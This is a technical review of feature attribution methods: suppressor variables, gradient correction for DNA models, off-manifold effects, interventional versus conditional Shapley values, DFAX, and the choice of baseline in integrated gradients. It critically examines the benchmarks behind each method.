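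The tuning favoured PatternLocal. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers ran 200 trials and kept the settings whose maps came closest to the true shapes in a validation set. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several competitors had none. The search covered kernel widths from 0.5 to 30, which included neighbourhoods wide enough for the correction to work. A hospital would not know the true shapes, so it could not choose the width this way.

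The second benchmark uses brain scans of healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The lesions in an image are either all round or all irregular, and the classifier has to tell which. The dataset has 7,500 images of 128 by 128 pixels, a third of them for training. PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, and the researchers evaluated every map twice, once in full and once with only the areas scoring above 0.9 out of 1.

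| Method | Distance, full map | Credit outside lesions, full map | Distance, above 0.9 | Credit outside lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

With full maps, PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters and far worse than integrated gradients. It had the smallest distance only above the threshold. Even there, integrated gradients assigned less credit outside the lesions, though their results varied greatly from image to image. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

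Gjølbye and colleagues consider the threshold more realistic because people look mainly at the most prominent areas. They suspect that weak credit spread over many superpixels inflated the errors in the full maps. Superpixels also limit how precisely a map can outline a lesion. Still, 83% of PatternLocal's strongest credit fell outside the lesions. The method works best when the same position means the same thing in every record, which is roughly true of brain scans but not of holiday photographs.

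### What counts as a correct attribution

The case for crediting $x_2$ is that the model uses it. If the second reading rises by 1, the output falls by 1. The weights predict this exactly, whereas the pattern $(1,0)$ predicts no change. An engineer responsible for the sensors needs the weights, because if the second sensor fails and reads zero, the whole heartbeat reappears in the output. Gjølbye and colleagues call PatternLocal faithful because it starts from a surrogate of the model, but the correction removes some of the surrogate's accurate information about the model.

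Patterns can also give non-zero scores to features that the model doesn't use. For example, an unused duplicate of the first sensor would get the same score as the original. If a bank's model uses income but not sex as an input, and the two are correlated, the pattern will give sex a non-zero score. An auditor could then wrongly accuse the bank of using sex in its model.

The argument against crediting $x_2$ is that readers may misinterpret its score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to subtract the right baseline from the marker. A doctor who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. An auditor checking whether the model uses sex would correctly conclude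 from the same score that it does.

The difference also matters when people use explanations to decide what to change. In the two-sensor record, the nearest input with an output of zero has both readings at 2.5, so a counterfactual explanation would suggest lowering the first reading and raising the second. Raising the second changes the prediction but does not affect $s$. *Feature salience* (2026) warns of such useless interventions, and of false discoveries when scientists use attributions to find causes. It also points out that a model may use a watermark as a suppressor, to remove unwanted variation, rather than as a shortcut to the answer. Attribution scores alone cannot distinguish these two uses.

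Wilming and colleagues object to the usual tests of faithfulness because they too count a suppressor as important. This is a flaw only if we already judge importance by statistical relevance. The tests give the right answer for someone who wants to know what the model depends on.

Statistical relevance also has a problem, as the XOR example shows. *Scrutinizing XAI* requires every important feature to depend on the target. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the label on their own, as is the suppressor, so by this rule none of the three features would be important. XAI-TRIS avoids this by also accepting features that the designers linked to the target, but real data don't come with a list of those features. Accepting features that are informative in combination wouldn't solve the problem either, because suppressors are informative in combination too.

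*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the suppressor's usefulness as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, such as $x_1$, which depends on both $s$ and $d$. The causes are independent until someone learns the collider's value. If the first sensor reads 3, a larger distractor implies a smaller signal, so $x_2$ becomes informative about $s$ despite having no other connection to it. In the XOR example, $x_1$ is linked to the label directly through $s_1$, but $x_3$ only through colliders. An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of how the data arose to separate relevant features from suppressors, and in difficult cases cannot get it from the records alone.

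Haufe and colleagues choose between the weights and the pattern based on the purpose. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs accurate decoding, and it doesn't matter if the weights are hard to interpret. A surgeon who needs to know where the signal comes from needs the pattern. For a linear model, an analyst can report both with little extra work. For the two sensors, the weights $(1,-1)$ and the pattern $(1,0)$ together show that the model depends on the second sensor and that this sensor contains none of the signal.

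## Gradients outside the space of valid DNA sequences

The weight of a suppressor variable affects the model's output on real records, but a gradient can also contain a component that has no effect on any input the model could receive. DNA models are a clear example, because researchers know exactly which inputs are valid. Some genomic models take a table of known genetic variants, as in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025), but the models discussed here take the sequence itself as input, letter by letter. They predict, for example, whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists use attributions to look for motifs, the short patterns that such proteins recognise.

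### Four numbers for every letter

One-hot encoding turns each DNA letter into four numbers. A becomes $(1,0,0,0)$, C becomes $(0,1,0,0)$, and so on, so a sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers. The four numbers at each position add up to 1. All sets of four non-negative numbers with that sum form a simplex, a flat three-dimensional surface inside a four-dimensional space, and the four letters are its corners.

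Training does not determine what the model does off this surface. Take a trained model $f$ and change it at one position:

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+c\,(x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the two models make identical predictions and have the same test error. But $c$ is now added to all four gradient values at that position. This is the noise that needs correcting, and it can be any number and can differ between positions.

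Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove it with a projection. The vector $n=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the surface. Subtracting the part of the gradient $G$ that points along $n$ gives

$$G^{\text{corrected}}=G-(G\cdot n)\,n=G-\mu\,(1,1,1,1),\qquad \mu=\tfrac14\,(G_A+G_C+G_G+G_T)$$

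At each position, the correction subtracts the mean of the four gradient values from each value. It takes one line of code and leaves the model unchanged, though it needs access to gradients.

Suppose the gradient at one position is $(0.9,\,0.7,\,0.8,\,0.6)$. Subtracting the mean, 0.75, gives the corrected values $(0.15,\,-0.05,\,0.05,\,-0.15)$. The original gradient is about 82 degrees from the surface, so almost all of it points away from valid data.

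The correction does not change the predicted effect of any mutation. Replacing A with C lowers the first input by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the gradient predicts a change of $0.7-0.9=-0.2$. The corrected values also give $-0.05-0.15=-0.2$. The correction therefore does not help an analyst who already scores mutations by this difference.

The correction matters for saliency maps that show only the score of the letter present. If that letter is A, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.15. The corrected score is always three quarters of the average drop in output that the gradient predicts when another letter replaces the current one. Here the predicted drops are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. At another position with an A, where the gradient is $(0.6,\,-0.2,\,-0.2,\,-0.2)$, the average predicted drop is 0.8, yet an uncorrected map ranks this A below the first one, at 0.6 against 0.9. Averaging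 over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, would not fix the ranking, because every copy's gradient would contain the same $c$.

Subtracting the mean is partly a convention. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the shared amount as a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change in a model's parameters that leaves every prediction the same. An analyst has to choose a rule for fixing this amount before the individual values mean anything. Subtracting the mean, which makes the values at each position sum to zero, is one rule. Another is to subtract the value of the letter in a reference sequence, which turns the first gradient above into $(0,\,-0.2,\,-0.1,\,-0.3)$ if that letter is A. Both rules preserve the differences between letters, but the second gives every reference letter a score of zero, so a map that showed only those letters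 would be blank.

### Synthetic sequences and real assays

To measure the benefit, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters each, in which they knew the important letters. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs drawn from a pool for five proteins, while the others drew on a larger pool of mostly different motifs. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the classes apart, each from 50 random initialisations, and compared the attributions before and after the correction with the true motif positions.

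The correction consistently improved the maps on all three measures of agreement with the true motifs. It did so for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over several baselines. Positions whose gradients pointed furthest off the surface improved most, with scores inside motifs becoming more accurate and spurious scores elsewhere shrinking.

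Large angles were common. The table gives the share of positions in each map whose gradient angle exceeded a given value. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the shares for four random numbers drawn independently from one normal distribution, for comparison.

| Angle from the surface | Trained networks | Random gradients |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
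| More than 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

The networks' gradients are therefore about as likely to point far off the surface as gradients with no preferred direction. The angles of random gradients also centre on zero, so the centring that Majdandzic and colleagues observe does not by itself show, as they conclude, that the learned function mostly follows the surface. If noise is equally strong in all four directions, the correction removes a quarter of its variance by removing one direction. For proteins, whose one-hot encoding has 20 values per position, it would remove only a twentieth.

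Some of the noise comes from the random weights a network has before training, and networks that started with larger weights ended up with larger off-surface gradients. In a linear model, this happens because when ordinary gradient descent processes a sequence with A at some position, it changes that position's weight for A and the model's constant term by the same amount. The sum of the position's four weights, minus the constant term, therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

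Real assays do not come with a list of the DNA letters that matter, so for ten experiments that recorded where proteins bind to DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues used the average saliency map of 50 slightly different networks as a substitute. The effects of random starting values mostly cancel in this average, so comparing a network's map with it is a reasonable test of whether the correction removes those effects. The comparison is a weaker test of whether the map is faithful to its own network, because that network may rely on different letters from the other 49.

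They also inspected maps from larger models, including DeepSTARR, which predicts how strongly a stretch of fruit-fly DNA enhances gene activity, and Basset, which predicts where DNA is accessible in 161 cell types and tissues. In the examples shown, motifs stood out more clearly after the correction. But the researchers chose examples that had large angles and for which the correction gave a compelling picture, so these maps don't show its typical effect. Selective examples are common in the field. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 genomics papers that used interpretability methods and found that most reported only one to three successes.

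### What the correction leaves behind

Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, since they rarely saw it make a map look worse. But they stress that it removes only one source of noise. The correction can make little difference even where the angle is large, often because the scores at that position were already low. The largest changes occur where all four values have the same sign, as in the first example above.

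Subtracting the mean also does not smooth a rough learned function, and this roughness makes gradients unstable for DNA as it does for photographs. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that this can happen even in models that predict held-out sequences well.

Even the gradient along the surface can be misleading, because real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex and training does not constrain the model between them. Suppose the output at one position is $x_C^2$. When the letter is A, the gradient is zero in every direction, so the correction changes nothing, even though replacing A with C raises the output from 0 to 1.

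In silico mutagenesis avoids both problems by replacing each letter in turn with the other three and running the model on the resulting sequences. Every input is a valid sequence, so the model's behaviour off the surface cannot affect the result, and Majdandzic and colleagues say that such methods do not need the correction. But a sequence of 200 letters needs 600 extra runs of the model. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) proposes an approximation that takes less computation, which accumulates gradients along a straight path towards a sequence made of a single repeated letter. Both ends of the path are valid sequences, so the path stays on the simplex.

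Mutating real sequences does not guarantee a useful explanation either. Zhou, Huang and Li compared five attribution methods on three large DNA models trained to predict protein binding. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. They also measured how much the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence overlapped with the known binding site. On one of the models, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF, a protein with a long, distinctive motif, but most overlaps were close to zero for SP1 and TBP.

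Off-surface gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because in silico mutagenesis and LIME also failed on SP1 and TBP, and neither method uses gradients. Zhou, Huang and Li suspect the overall mix of letters, since SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. A model could learn to predict binding from that mix without finding the site. In that case, a map that missed the site could still correctly show what the model uses.

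### Averaging over mutated sequences

SmoothGrad's noisy copies are not valid DNA, because adding Gaussian noise to a one-hot encoding moves it off the simplex. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, average over mutated sequences instead. Their method, SEAM, has four main steps:

1. Make 100,000 copies of a sequence and mutate each letter with a probability of 10%. A copy of a 249-letter sequence has about 25 mutations.
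2. Compute an attribution map for each copy and subtract the mean at each position, as in the 2023 correction.
3. Group similar maps into clusters.
4. Average the maps within each cluster, and check which letters its sequences have in common.

The clustering is necessary because mutations can change how a sequence works. In one fruit-fly sequence, a single substitution turned a binding site for an activating protein into a site for a repressor. Averaging over all the copies would have mixed the two mechanisms.

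SEAM also separates binding sites from a diffuse background signal that hardly changes when the sequence mutates. It uses entropy to measure how varied the letters at each position are within a cluster. A position that mutates freely has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. If the entropy is less than half that, the letter is probably essential to the cluster's mechanism. SEAM sets the scores at such positions to zero and averages the remaining scores across all clusters to estimate the background. It then subtracts a scaled version of this background from each cluster's map. This made the binding sites clearer in the human gene PPIF's promoter, the region where the cell begins to transcribe the gene.

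Seitz and colleagues found nearly the same background with different attribution methods and with models trained on two different assays of DNA accessibility. This agreement rules out random noise, the reason researchers often give for dismissing the background. At the PPIF promoter, the background followed the proportion of G and C, which affects how DNA is packed in the cell. Seitz and colleagues conclude that it probably reflects real biology, though they do not know its exact origin. The agreement is weaker evidence of a biological origin, because the models shared an architecture and learned from the same genome, so they could have learned the same shortcut. A biologist who wants to know what the model uses should therefore keep the background map.

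The averages describe a neighbourhood of mutated sequences, most of which do not exist in nature. Nagai and colleagues warn that analyses of this kind depend on the model making reliable predictions for sequences unlike its training data, which is not guaranteed. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method also shares a limitation of ordinary attribution maps, which add up the effects of single letters and can miss interactions between them.

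### Data without a known surface

The encoding of DNA defines the surface that valid inputs lie on, but for photographs or loan applications an analyst has to estimate that surface from the data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that the problem is general, because training determines a classifier's behaviour only along the data manifold and leaves gradients perpendicular to it free to take almost any value.

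They illustrate this with a bank whose model scores loan applicants by gender $g$ and income $i$, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid $t$, which always equals $0.4i$. The two formulas

$$0.9g+0.1i\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9g+400.1i-1000t$$

then give every applicant the same score. In the second formula, the huge weights on income and taxes hide the discrimination by gender.

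The remedy is to project the gradient onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at the explained input. If $q_1,\dots,q_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space, the projected gradient is

$$\hat h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}q_j\,\big(q_j\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the mean at each DNA position is a special case. For the bank, both formulas now give about $(0.90,\,0.086,\,0.034)$, and gender again has the largest score.

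Projection could help more with images than with DNA. In a sequence of 200 letters, 200 of the 800 input directions point off the surface. In images, Anders and colleagues expect the great majority of directions to point off it. They retrained image classifiers so that every saliency map resembled the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. After projection, the maps of the original and retrained classifiers looked alike again and were less noisy than before.

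Estimating the tangent space is the hard part. One method fits a flat surface through the training images nearest to the input. This works only if those images are slight variations of the input, and the number of training images needed to ensure this grows very quickly with the dimension of the manifold. A grid with ten images along each of ten directions would contain ten billion images. The method worked for small images of digits and clothing, but the photographs in CIFAR-10 were too sparse for it.

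For CIFAR-10, Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it with a decoder. The decoder's derivatives show how the image changes as the code changes, and the $d$ strongest directions of change serve as the tangent space. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers call the task "expensive and challenging" for larger collections such as ImageNet. The analyst also has to choose $d$. If $d$ is too small, the projection removes real evidence, and if it is too large, noise remains.

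Projection also depends on the units of the features. This is not a problem for DNA, because all four numbers have the same scale. In the bank example, projection attributes about 14% of the income effect to taxes, even though the original model did not use them. If the bank records taxes in a unit ten times smaller, that share rises to 94%.

A more serious risk is that the data may leave the surface after deployment. If the tax rate rises from 40% to 41%, the bank's first formula still gives the same scores, but the second lowers every score by ten times the applicant's income. The two models have identical projected explanations, so comparing them would not reveal this risk. Valid DNA letters always stay on their surface, but a program that encodes an unreadable letter as four zeros would create an input off it.

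## Artificial inputs in LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients often run the model on inputs that could never occur. KernelSHAP hides a feature of one person's record by replacing its value with another person's, which can produce a six-year-old with a mortgage. LIME covers parts of a photograph with grey patches. Integrated gradients often start from an input of all zeros, which in a patient's record would mean a blood pressure of zero. In these cases, the noise is in the inserted values, which carry no information about the record the analyst wants to explain.

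Training does not constrain the model's output on these artificial inputs, yet that output affects the scores. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured the effect using synthetic data for which the correct explanation was known. Each record had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five features gave the opposite reading. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found the outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if the five reversed features did not get the five highest Shapley values.

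When replacement values came from random records, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate was far lower when the replacements were consistent with the known features. Combining two normal records with different hidden values creates a record that looks like an outlier, so the calculation itself produced many false outliers.

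The answer key in this test is based on how the data was generated rather than on what the forest computes. Five readings of 0 are unusual only alongside fifteen readings of 1, so the forest needs features from both groups. The test counted a high score for the seventh feature as an error, but that score might describe the forest correctly.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The Shapley formula needs the model's output $f(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. There are two common definitions:

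$$f_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad f_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing ones. The interventional definition takes the missing values from any record. The conditional, or on-manifold, definition takes them only from records that match the explained record on the known features.

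The difference appears even in the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which ignores its second feature. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, both features average 0, and both equal 1 in the record being explained. The table gives $f(S)$ for each set $S$ of known features and the resulting Shapley values.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional, exact copy | Conditional, noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
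| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** | **(0.75, 0.25)** |

When $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, knowing either one is equally informative, so the conditional values split the credit evenly. In the last column, $x_2$ also contains measurement noise with the same variance as $x_1$. If the data are normally distributed, $x_1$ then averages only 0.5 when $x_2$ reads 1, and half of the second feature's credit moves to the first, even though the model and the two readings are unchanged.

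An error in a single reading can also change the conditional values, which are $(x_1-x_2/4,\ x_2/4)$ in the noisy case. If the second sensor reads −2 instead of 1, they change from $(0.75,\,0.25)$ to $(1.5,\,-0.5)$, even though the model never uses that sensor. The interventional values stay at $(1,\,0)$.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional definition, using a version of the copy example in which the features are 0 or 1. They object that the conditional definition gives $x_2$ credit although the function does not depend on it. Their broader argument is about causes. Whatever connects the features in the outside world, it is the numbers fed into the model that cause its output, and an analyst can set one of those numbers and leave the others alone. Causal inference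 writes such an intervention with the operator "do", and for a model's inputs

$$\mathbb E\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional definition. Lundberg and Lee used it to approximate the conditional definition. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional definition is the right one, and that it was a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional one more accurately.

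They also compared the two definitions on linear models, some fitted to smartphone motion data. They took a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average as the correct score, and the interventional values came closer to it. But for a linear model this score is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiment measures how far apart the definitions are and can't show which one is right.

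Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking can place features high even when they hardly affect the model's output. An applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision therefore needs interventional values. However, the test assumes that people can change one feature without affecting the others, which is often untrue of income and debt.

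Their second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigns importance to genes that the lasso left out. Conditional values therefore suit a biologist looking for candidate genes.

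Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data from 25,535 people, without using body mass index. When they added it to the list of features to explain, it received credit because it was correlated with the others, and their scores shrank. If a table contains $d$ identical columns and the model uses one, that column gets $1/d$ of the credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show the same dilution in measures of importance across a population, and warn that it can make the only feature that matters look negligible.

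An auditor may still want a score that detects indirect influence. Frye and colleagues compared two networks that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They had fine-tuned the second so that changing the entry for sex hardly affected its output. The networks agreed on more than 98.5% of the records, yet the interventional score for sex was zero for the second network, while the conditional scores were similar for both. If the first network's decisions were biased, the second's were too, but an auditor would have reason to suspect the second only from its conditional scores. Like patterns, however, conditional scores would not prove that either network uses the entry for sex.

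Conditional values still credit suppressor variables, so they are not a pure measure of statistical relevance either. Neither definition is right for every purpose, so a reader needs to know which one produced a score. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper that reports Shapley values name the variant it used. Software users may not have chosen the variant themselves. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, use the interventional definition by default.

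People may also prefer explanations based on less realistic inputs. In a study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws each missing feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among those features.

### Estimating the conditional values

Replacing interventional with conditional values is a data-centric correction, but it requires records that match the one being explained. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. If everyone in a table has a different income, only the explained record matches the explained income. Income alone then appears to determine the output completely, as does any other feature with unique values. If every feature has unique values, they all get equal scores whatever the model computes.

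Frye and colleagues therefore learn the conditional values with a second network, in one of two ways. The first trains a generative model to fill in missing features, and the analyst can reuse it for any model that works with the same data. The second trains a surrogate $g$ that receives only the known features and predicts the explained model's output, by minimising

$$\mathbb E\big[\,|f(x)-g(x_S)|^2\,\big]$$

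over many records and random sets of known features. The best possible $g$ under this criterion is exactly $f_{\text{cond}}$. Both approaches need only the model's outputs, so they are model-agnostic in the strict sense, but the surrogate needs fresh training for each explained model.

On handwritten digits, the squared error was 0.0448 with random replacements, 0.0257 with the generative model and 0.0121 with the surrogate. On a small survey of drug use, where the researchers could calculate the conditional values directly, the surrogate's error was 0.0441 and the lowest possible error was 0.0436. These figures show that the surrogate estimates the conditional values well, but they are not evidence against interventional values, which are not designed to minimise this error.

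The second network can also make mistakes, and users have few ways to detect them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two packages that offer conditional estimates do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

### DFAX

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid artificial records. They consider an attribution valid only if it is based on unmodified data from the distribution on which the model operates. LIME and the usual forms of SHAP do not meet this requirement. A form of SHAP that retrains the model for every subset of features does, but it takes far too long to compute.

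Their method, DFAX (distributional feature attribution explanations), works in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the training records and note the predicted classes.
2. For each feature, estimate how common every value is among records with the same predicted class as the explained record, and among all other records.
3. Subtract the second density from the first at the explained record's value.

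$$I_s(x^*)=p_s(x^*_s\mid \hat y=y^*)-p_s(x^*_s\mid \hat y\ne y^*)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class of a training record, and $y^*$ is the predicted class of the explained record $x^*$. The densities come from kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each data point and averages the bumps. DFAX doesn't use gradients or require further access to the classifier once the predictions are available.

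Suppose a classifier checks only whether $x_1$ is positive, where $x_1$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. For a record with $x_1=x_2=1$, DFAX with perfect density estimates gives both features a score of 0.48. If $x_2$ also contains noise with the same variance as $x_1$, and the analyst rescales $x_2$ to variance 1, the scores are 0.48 for $x_1$ and 0.32 for $x_2$. DFAX therefore gives a positive score to a feature the classifier doesn't use because that feature is associated with the predictions, as conditional Shapley values do.

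DFAX also misses features that matter only in combination, because it examines one feature at a time. In an XOR problem, where the class depends on whether two independent signals have the same sign, DFAX gives both signals a score of zero.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten tabular, text and image datasets, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. The Deletion test replaces the highest-scoring features first and tracks the probability of the predicted class, which should fall quickly. The Insertion test restores those features first, and the probability should rise quickly. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. DLIME is a version of LIME that uses a cluster of real training records instead of random probes.

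| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX, Gaussian kernel | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 |

DFAX also did well in a test on breast cancer tissue. The data covered 527 cells with measurements of 314 genes, and the classifier predicted each cell's tissue type. Li and Ting kept the 157 highest-scoring genes for each cell and gave the others random values. The prediction stayed the same for 95.64% of cells with DFAX's scores and for 79.51% with DLIME's. DFAX was the fastest method in their timing comparison on three datasets.

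All these tests fill the removed features with random numbers, so the scores depend on the classifier's behaviour on artificial inputs. Li and Ting reply that their requirement applies to building an explanation, not to testing it. That is consistent, but it means a high score doesn't show that DFAX describes the classifier's behaviour on real data better than SHAP does.

SHAP's results are also surprisingly poor. On a dataset of rice grains, it barely beat a random ranking on Deletion, with 0.705 against 0.722, and did worse than random on Insertion. The classifier was a logistic regression, and the features and their replacement values both averaged zero. Under those conditions, interventional Shapley values on the log-odds scale equal the average drop in log-odds from replacing each feature, so ranking by them should do well. SHAP's settings may therefore explain part of DFAX's lead.

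### What counts as nothing

Integrated gradients use a baseline instead of replacement values from other records. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how arbitrary that baseline can be. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the network to match. If a first-layer unit computes $w^\top x+b$, adding a constant $m$ to the inputs and replacing $b$ with $b-w^\top m$ leaves its output unchanged:

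$$w^\top(x+m)+b-w^\top m=w^\top x+b$$

The two networks made identical predictions and had identical gradients. But integrated gradients multiply each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, the black background scored zero in the first network, and the white strokes scored zero in the second. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input caused the same problem, and averaging over noisy copies of the image did not remove it from either method.

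When Kindermans and colleagues added a single number to every image, a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data gave identical maps, because it shifted along with the images. This baseline failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black one. Shifting the original baseline by the same checkerboard would restore the original scores exactly.

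An all-zero baseline means black in one network and white in the other, so one could blame the user for choosing it. The experiment is still a useful warning, because software often uses zero by default and preprocessing determines what zero means. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data. For example, subtracting each pixel's training average cancels any constant shift, and zero then represents the average image. A constant shift doesn't affect interventional Shapley values if the replacement values come from records with the same shift.

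For some data, zero does not correspond to any real state. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out that no heart produces a trace of zeros, and that cardiologists compare a recording with a resting one. They therefore use a resting electrocardiogram as the baseline. Heartbeats in the two recordings rarely line up, which would produce spurious scores, so the method tries every shift of the baseline within one heartbeat and keeps the one that best matches the recording being explained. For a network that recognises physical activity, the highest scores fell on the P and T waves, two recognisable parts of each beat. A cardiologist would find this plausible, but it doesn't establish that the network relies on those waves.

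Photographs have no natural baseline comparable to a resting heartbeat. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the faithfulness score of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs depended on the baseline. The score, where higher is better, was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with a uniform image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that expected gradients reduce the dependence on any one baseline by drawing many baselines from the data.

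Faithfulness tests also need a baseline, so they can't settle which baseline to use. In *Back to the Baseline*, posted in December 2025, Picard, Boissin and colleagues ran the Deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet50, and the ranking changed considerably with the baseline. A linear model shows why. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, which is what integrated gradients with a zero baseline measure. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, which is what the plain gradient measures. Li and Ting used one kind of replacement in their tests, so DFAX's lead could change with another.

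Insertion gave steadier rankings, but it starts from an image made entirely of baseline values. On average, 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, so the steadiness reflects how the network handles such images. Picard and colleagues found that existing baselines that removed more information also produced less realistic images.

Realistic replacements can put the removed evidence back. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model will fill in a missing background with more snow, and a missing dog with snow as well. The classifier's confidence stays high, so the snow looks unimportant. The same happens with the conditional values in the copy example, because removing $x_1$ makes no difference while $x_2$ is still known.

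Their alternative is an image optimised to bring the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. It removed more information for a given loss of realism than the other baselines. It differs between networks, because an image that looks empty to a person may still contain features that a network treats as evidence for some class. Computing it requires access to the network's internal activations.

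### How far the scores can move

Methods that remove features have one advantage over plain gradients, which is that a small change to the input can have only a limited effect on their scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for Shapley values

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;C\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

$$C=\begin{cases}L&\text{fixed baseline or interventional}\\ L+2BM&\text{conditional}\end{cases}$$

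Here $d$ is the number of features, $L$ is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change, and $B$ is the largest size of the output. The constant $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change as the known ones change.

The bound explains why Shapley values stayed steady at the kink of the maximum of two inputs, where the gradient flipped between points 0.014 apart. The maximum has $L=1$ and $d=2$, so the Shapley values could move by at most 0.04, and they moved by 0.014. A gradient has no such limit unless it changes smoothly.

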